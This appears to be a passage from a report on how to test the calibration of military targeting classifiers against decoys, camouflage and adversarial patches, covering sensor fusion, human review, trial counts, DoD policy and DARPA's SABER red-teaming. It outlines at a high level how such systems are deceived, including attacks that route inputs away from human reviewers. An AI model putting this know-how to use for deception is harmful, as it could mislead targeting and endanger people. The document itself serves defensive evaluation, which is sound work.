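On each of the four networks tested, TriScore was on average better than any of 15 existing methods at separating attacked pictures from ordinary ones. Several of the other methods did little better than chance on at least one network. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so these results don't show how TriScore would cope with an enemy who tries to keep all three signals looking normal at once.

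Adversarial training can make such detectors harder to fool. *RODEO* (2025) measures how often an unfamiliar picture gets a higher strangeness score than a familiar one. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the figure was 93.1% before an attack and 0.0% after a strong one, so the attack reversed the ranking. With adversarial training, the figures were 87.4% and 70.2%. On MVTec AD, a collection of images of manufactured objects with and without defects, the figures with adversarial training were only 61.5% and 14.9%. This result may be more relevant to decoys, because a defective object can look very similar to a sound one, as a decoy can to a real target.

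*HALO* (2025) uses a simple two-dimensional model to show that making a classifier's labels robust to attack doesn't make its detection of unfamiliar inputs robust. For robust detection, the classifier needs to train on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

An alarm about an unfamiliar object is weak evidence of deception. Suppose 20 of 10,000 objects are striped trucks, and the detector flags 18 of the trucks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 499 of the 9,980 ordinary objects, so analysts have to check 517 alarms to find 18 trucks.

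### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right label (its coverage). Engineers take pictures that the network has not trained on and record the probability it gives to each picture's correct label. With 99 pictures and a coverage target of 90%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If the cut-off is 0.15, the set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

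The guarantee assumes that the new picture is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any order of the 100 pictures is equally likely. The probability the network assigns to the new picture's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. This holds however inaccurate the network is, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes, but a poor network tends to produce larger sets.

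The number of labels in the set can serve as a warning. Probabilities of 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus give a set containing only "tank". Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the same labels give a set containing "tank" and "truck", and the system could pass that picture to an analyst.

A decoy is not exchangeable with benign test pictures, because an enemy chose it to mislead. If a dummy tank gets the first set of probabilities, the system returns "tank" alone, with no sign of doubt. The correct answer, "decoy", isn't one of the classifier's labels, so no cut-off can put it in the prediction set. Coverage on decoys is therefore zero, and if one picture in ten shows a decoy, coverage over all pictures falls from 90% to 81%.

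Adversarial perturbations also break exchangeability. In tests on CIFAR-10, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) found that ordinary conformal sets lost their coverage under attack, while robust versions kept it. A robust version allows for the largest effect an attack of a stated size could have. If such an attack can lower the probability of the correct label by at most 0.10, engineers can lower the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.05, and the sets will still contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. But the ordinary picture with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 then gets both "tank" and "truck", which gives analysts more work.

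*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) offers an alternative for users who want small sets. It keeps the original cut-off and calculates a bound on how far coverage could fall that holds for all perturbation sizes at once. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within chosen limits and finds that adversarial training makes the sets smaller.

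An attacker may prefer to make the label sets too large to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that enlarges them as much as possible without knowing the defender's cut-off. If the system sends every picture with more than one label to human analysts, this attack could overwhelm them.

The robust guarantees, like certified calibration, apply only to perturbations below a stated size, so they offer little protection against camouflage nets and none against decoys. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single mechanism deals with every kind of attack.

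### Checking one sensor against another

A canvas tank has no hot engine, and a printed patch does not affect radar. Combining sensors should therefore expose many deceptions that work on a camera. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) explains this reasoning for self-driving cars, where the system can reject an object as noise if it appears to one sensor but not to another. An enemy has to deceive optical, infrared and radar sensors with signals that match in place and time, which costs more and takes more skill than making a painted plywood decoy.

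Decoy makers have worked for years on deceiving more than one kind of sensor. According to the defence publisher Janes, Inflatech uses hot air to give its inflatables an infrared signature, and reflectors and special film to deceive radar. Finabel lists visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures among those a realistic decoy must copy. Knight describes how American decoys developed similarly, from inflatables to devices that imitate electromagnetic signals.

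Armies can also combine separate devices. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in Germany in which American soldiers put radio emitters next to inflatable guns. The opposing force was searching for that type of signal and would find what looked like a gun beside it. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* treats false objects and false emissions as two parts of one deception. Udinmwen's *Mockingbird system uses fake RF emissions to bait enemy sensors* (December 2026) reports on a new Ukrainian system meant to project false radar and aircraft signals up to 100 kilometres away.

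Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake 5% of ordinary objects for tanks. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same object for a tank 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 objects. Now suppose the enemy sets out 100 inflatable decoys with heaters and reflectors, and each sensor mistakes 90% of them for tanks. Even if the sensors' errors are still independent, both will mistake about 81 of the decoys for tanks, while the error rates for ordinary objects would predict fewer than one.

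Measuring the error rates on decoys solves only part of the problem. Suppose half of the decoys have reflectors and the rest are bare canvas:

| Decoys | Camera fooled | Radar fooled | Both fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with reflectors | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 50 bare canvas | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| All 100 | 60 | 50 | 42 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 decoys that fool both sensors. The true figure is 42, because decoys that fool the camera tend to fool the radar too. The share of decoys that fool both can be as high as the smaller of the two sensors' error rates, which is 50% here.

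Wrongly assuming that two sensors err independently can turn two less confident errors into a more confident one. Suppose tanks and decoys are equally common, and each sensor's classifier reports "tank" at 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. A system that assumes independent errors multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1, or a confidence of 0.90. That passes a threshold of 0.8, although neither sensor reached it alone. If the same decoys always fool both sensors, the second reading adds no information and the combined confidence should stay at 0.75.

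Most of the experimental evidence comes from self-driving cars, which often use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects from 2021 that deceived a camera and lidar together and evaded every combined detector tested. It also covers a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar. In another study, false signals to the lidar alone compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that also used a camera.

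*Cross-Modal Phantom* describes an attack that makes a false object appear in the same place to the camera and the lidar, so comparing the two sensors supports the error. The researchers simulated the sensor readings and did not build the equipment to produce them, so their result shows a weakness in the logic of combining sensors but not how easily an enemy could exploit it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that attacks designed for combined sensors remain much less studied than those on single sensors.

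Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the system more likely to miss camouflaged tanks. If each sensor finds 80% of real tanks and their misses are independent, they will agree on only 64% of the tanks. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor will find 96%, but it will also accept 68 of the 100 decoys in the table instead of 42. The better rule depends on whether the enemy is mainly hiding tanks or faking them, and an enemy can do both at once.

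### What human review adds

A person reviewing doubtful cases can use knowledge the system lacks, such as whether a tank could have reached a particular field. But people may also trust advice they have good reason to question.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a second opinion that, unknown to the participants, was random. When the robot disagreed in the first experiment, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, they changed it in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants who changed their answer had initially been less sure of it than those who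 kept it.

The task was hard, and the participants were civilians. Holbrook and colleagues say that it doesn't represent real military procedures.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found much less deference to AI among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, than among members of the public of similar age and education. It reused the design of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which people use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it is friendly, receive advice and may then change their answer. In the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from an AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

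Training may explain part of the gap between cadets and the public, but the much larger gap between the two studies is probably due more to the tasks. The cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. An analyst looking at a good dummy tank may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because the picture that deceived the classifier is also the analyst's main evidence. The analyst is more likely to notice the error with a striped truck, since a person can see at once that it is a truck.

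The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Giving weight to testing is sensible if the tests resemble the task. But if the tests used only benign data, a good test record could make officers more willing to accept a decoy as a tank.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials. That figure seems to include cadets who kept an answer the advice had confirmed, because the analysis covers nearly all the easier trials with AI advice.

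Numerical confidence scores can mislead people too. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The misuse rate, meaning reliance on wrong advice, was 41% in this group and 28% among people whose AI was well calibrated. Helping people judge their own abilities better may not solve this. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that such help made people less likely to ignore good advice but no less likely to follow bad advice.

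A confidence threshold creates a different problem, because the analyst never sees the most confident errors. Suppose a system labels 100 decoys as tanks, 70 of them with confidence of at least 0.8, and sends only the other 30 to an analyst. An analyst who recognises 80% of those catches 24, and the system acts on the remaining 76. Even if the analyst caught all 30, the system would still act on 70. If the analyst instead reviewed all 100 but, swayed by the high scores, recognised only half of the 70 confident errors, the analyst would catch 59.

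The threshold also distorts what the army learns from these reviews. Every error the analyst corrects had a low score, so in the records the system will appear to be unsure whenever it is wrong. An army that trusts those records may lower the threshold to save analysts' time, which lets more decoys through without review.

More elaborate systems learn when to hand a case to a person instead of using a fixed threshold. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that an attacker can alter an input so that the system sends it to the wrong expert or to one the attacker has picked. An enemy could then keep a deceptive picture away from the analyst most likely to recognise the deception, even if the classifier's confidence was low.

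## How calibration could be tested against deception

An army's records leave out most confident errors, so testers have to measure how often they occur on a range where they know what every object is and someone is trying to fool the system.

### What the results should include

A test result applies only to the kind of enemy the testers assumed, so they should begin by writing down a threat model. It might describe an enemy who has no access to the model, can buy inflatable tanks with heaters, knows the drones' usual altitude and wants to draw fire onto dummies. It should also specify how many designs the enemy can try and whether the enemy finds out which ones worked. Attacks by an insider who can alter the video stream need a separate test. Certified calibration can't replace these trials, since it covers only small changes to pixels.

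Testers should fix the confidence threshold for action before they see any scores. Otherwise they could set it just above the score of the most confident error and report no errors above the threshold.

Here are invented results for a detector with a threshold of 0.8, with 300 independent trials in each row:

| Deception | Confident errors | Hesitant errors | Missed detections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
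| None | 6 | 9 | 15 | 270 |
| Decoys | 120 | 60 | – | 120 |
| Camouflage nets | 3 | 27 | 180 | 90 |
| Printed patches | 30 | 45 | 15 | 210 |

Ignoring a decoy counts as correct. Judged by confident errors alone, the detector seems to do better against nets than with no deception, although it misses 60% of the netted vehicles. Pooling the three kinds of deception gives a confident-error rate of 17%, which does not represent any one of them. Running three times as many net trials would have lowered the pooled rate to 11% with the same detector.

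Confident errors per trial measure how often a deception works, but an operator about to act needs to know what share of confident calls are wrong. Suppose 57 of the 90 correct labels under nets had a confidence of at least 0.8. The 3 confident errors would then be 5% of the 60 confident calls, compared with 1% of all trials.

ECE is still worth reporting for each row, along with average confidence and accuracy, which together show whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident. Patches also need a control of the same size.

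### What testers can measure and what only the enemy knows

Testers can measure how often a given decoy scores like a real target. If a detector reports "tank" with a score of 0.8 or more in 80 of 100 independent passes over real tanks and 20 of 100 over dummies, the dummies reach the threshold a quarter as often as the real tanks, so $l$ is 0.25. The 95% interval for $l$ runs from about 0.17 to 0.37.

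The real tanks in the test should look as they would in war. If the tanks are under nets and only 40 of the 100 passes reach the threshold, $l$ doubles to 0.5 even though the dummy hasn't changed.

Testers can report how many decoys would make the system unacceptable, even though no trial can show how many the enemy will field. Suppose 90% of confident calls are right on benign data and a commander needs at least 70%. If $l$ is 0.25, the earlier decoy-ratio formula shows that the share falls below 70% at about 1.3 decoys per tank. Given the uncertainty in $l$, the limit could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.9. Intelligence staff can then judge whether the enemy is likely to have that many, and can revise the judgment without repeating the trials.

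### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system makes no confident errors in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The 95% describes the strength of the test, not the classifier's confidence score. Thirty trials without a confident error rule out only confident-error rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 such trials. That 1% bound takes 473 trials if the system makes one confident error and 628 if it makes two.

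Three hundred pictures of one decoy are not 300 independent trials, because similar frames tend to give the same result. The usual correction for $n$ pictures taken in groups of $m$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table applies it to 10 decoys photographed 30 times each, with no confident errors.

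| Similarity within a group ($\rho$) | Effective trials | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The correction is approximate, and testers cannot estimate $\rho$ for errors directly from a test in which the classifier made none. They can get a rough idea of it by comparing how much the confidence scores vary between decoys with how much they vary between pictures of the same decoy.

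Whether trials count as independent depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about one model of inflatable tank, testers can use many copies at different sites, in different weather and from different altitudes. A claim about inflatable tanks in general requires many designs, and there may not be 300 to buy. If testers use only one design, $n$ is 1 for the general claim and the upper bound is 95%.

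Even a sound 1% bound on confident errors holds only if the enemy picks designs the way the testers did. An enemy who can try designs against a similar model will keep the ones that work. If each new design has a 1% chance of causing a confident error, an enemy who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does.

Testers can allow for this by splitting the work into two stages. First, a red team, playing the enemy, spends a fixed time and budget searching for the most deceptive design, with access to the system's scores if the threat model permits. The testers then freeze that design and run new independent trials on it. They can't use the error rate from the search in the formula, because the red team chose each design based on earlier results.

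### What American defence bodies ask for

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure lists decoys and spoofing among the causes. On a plain reading, testing on benign data alone wouldn't satisfy the directive.

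Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the wording used to be "ensure" and calls the new version a softer requirement. The new version is also closer to what testing can show, since no number of trials can bring the upper bound on an error rate down to zero. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, and it uses "confidence" only to mean people's trust in a weapon, not a classifier's score. It sets no limit on confident errors. However, it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing evaluation metrics and minimum thresholds of risk, so the Pentagon could add such a limit without rewriting the directive.

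The directive also has gaps in coverage. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, which seems to leave out a surveillance drone whose classifier only suggests targets to an analyst. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected, must go through realistic testing but not the review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego responded in a letter that warned an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming Americans or their allies. The deadline passed in early September, and a search found no published revision, though one may exist.

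DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), developed defences and ways to test them. DARPA said existing evaluations relied on simplistic measures that may have little to do with security, and it planned to test GARD's defences in scenarios instead. The programme produced a public testbed, Armory, and software tools. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools.

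Its successor in this area, SABER, sends red teams against whole systems in the field. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that laboratory attacks give an upper limit on the danger and that nobody knows how close a real enemy could come to it. The program plans two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The red team can use printed objects, hacking and electronic warfare, but gets no passwords or model weights in advance.

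DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system, so DARPA can see how much access matters. The team will also have to deal with several sensors, such as the drone's colour and thermal cameras. In these respects, SABER comes closer to a proper test against deception than any published experiment on military vehicles.

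Its measure of success, however, leaves out the classifier's confidence:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the $\theta$ values are weights. If an attack cuts drones' mission success from 80% to 40%, $P$ is 0.5 whether the drones attacked dummies at 0.95 confidence or flew home without finding anything.

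If the three weights are equal and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.4, the score is about 2.3. If the red team then finds a cheaper way to do the same damage and $C$ falls to 0.1, the score rises by 30%, to 3.0. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over the nine months of each exercise, so the red team could achieve most of that increase without making the drones perform any worse. The score mainly measures the red team's progress, although rewarding cheap attacks makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use them. To measure the rate of confident errors, testers would have to log the label, the confidence and the true object for every detection, which they could do in the same exercises at little extra cost.

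SABER is still under way, and a search found no published results. DARPA's programme page says that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If DARPA's 24-month schedule started around then, the drone exercise would end in early 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract and that the systems under test should reach the field within one to three years.

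Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. A calibration test on stored image files leaves out most of these attacks.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more useful for writing a threat model than for designing a test procedure, since NIST describes it as guidance on terminology, types of attack and the limits of possible defences. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks partly by the property they violate. A decoy that draws a confident "tank" violates the system's integrity, while a flood of doubtful cases that overwhelms the analysts violates its availability. A threat model should specify which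 of these the enemy wants, because a higher threshold for action may reduce the harm from one and increase the harm from the other.

### Why a result needs a date

Defense One's November 2025 analysis *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes how the Chinese military is preparing to fight an opponent's AI. Its doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" targets data, algorithms and computing power. To attack data, troops learn to change how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that a model misidentifies it. Military writers also urge planners to study how enemy algorithms reach decisions and then act in ways the algorithms don't predict.

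In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side fired at decoy guns and false signatures that had deceived its sensors and AI-assisted targeting. By the time it seemed to have wiped out the other side's artillery, it had given away its own positions by firing and lost more than half of its firing units. The account comes from the winning commander and includes no confidence scores, so it doesn't show what the targeting software reported about the decoys.

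Chinese companies sell equipment that suits this doctrine. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light. Yangzhou Spark offers signature simulators and radar reflectors, and the inflatable maker Gauss has a full-size radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. RealAI sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model. It is meant for defence, but an attacker could use the same kind of tool to search for deceptive designs. Advertisements and doctrine are weak evidence that any of this works against a particular classifier, but they are much better evidence that a capable opponent intends to keep changing its methods, which is enough to make an old test result unreliable.

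Test results should therefore carry a date, the model version, a list of the deceptions tested and a rule for when to test again. Retraining should trigger a new test because it changes the scores, and so should a new sensor, a different operating altitude or the appearance of a decoy or paint scheme that wasn't on the list. Results should also expire, since the enemy may introduce something that nobody notices. The Department of Defense directive already contains parts of such a rule. An autonomous weapon that has been through senior review needs another if the countermeasures it is expected to face change substantially, and the service that owns a weapon must watch for changes that call for more testing. The new yearly review covers the policy itself, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says has never had a fixed revision cycle before, and does not include retesting individual weapons.

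Operational data can also trigger a retest. Suppose testing supported the claim that at most 1% of confident calls are wrong, and the army later checks 50 randomly chosen confident calls against the truth. If the claim still held, three or more errors would turn up in at most about 1.4% of such samples, so three errors would be a good reason to retest. The sample has to include calls that no analyst reviewed. To look for missed detections, people could search a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing.

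A retest also needs decoys that the model hasn't trained on, so testers should keep some designs out of the training data. Defense One recommends including real and fake targets in every major exercise. These exercises would regularly test the model on new decoys if the opposing force were free to bring designs the engineers had never seen.
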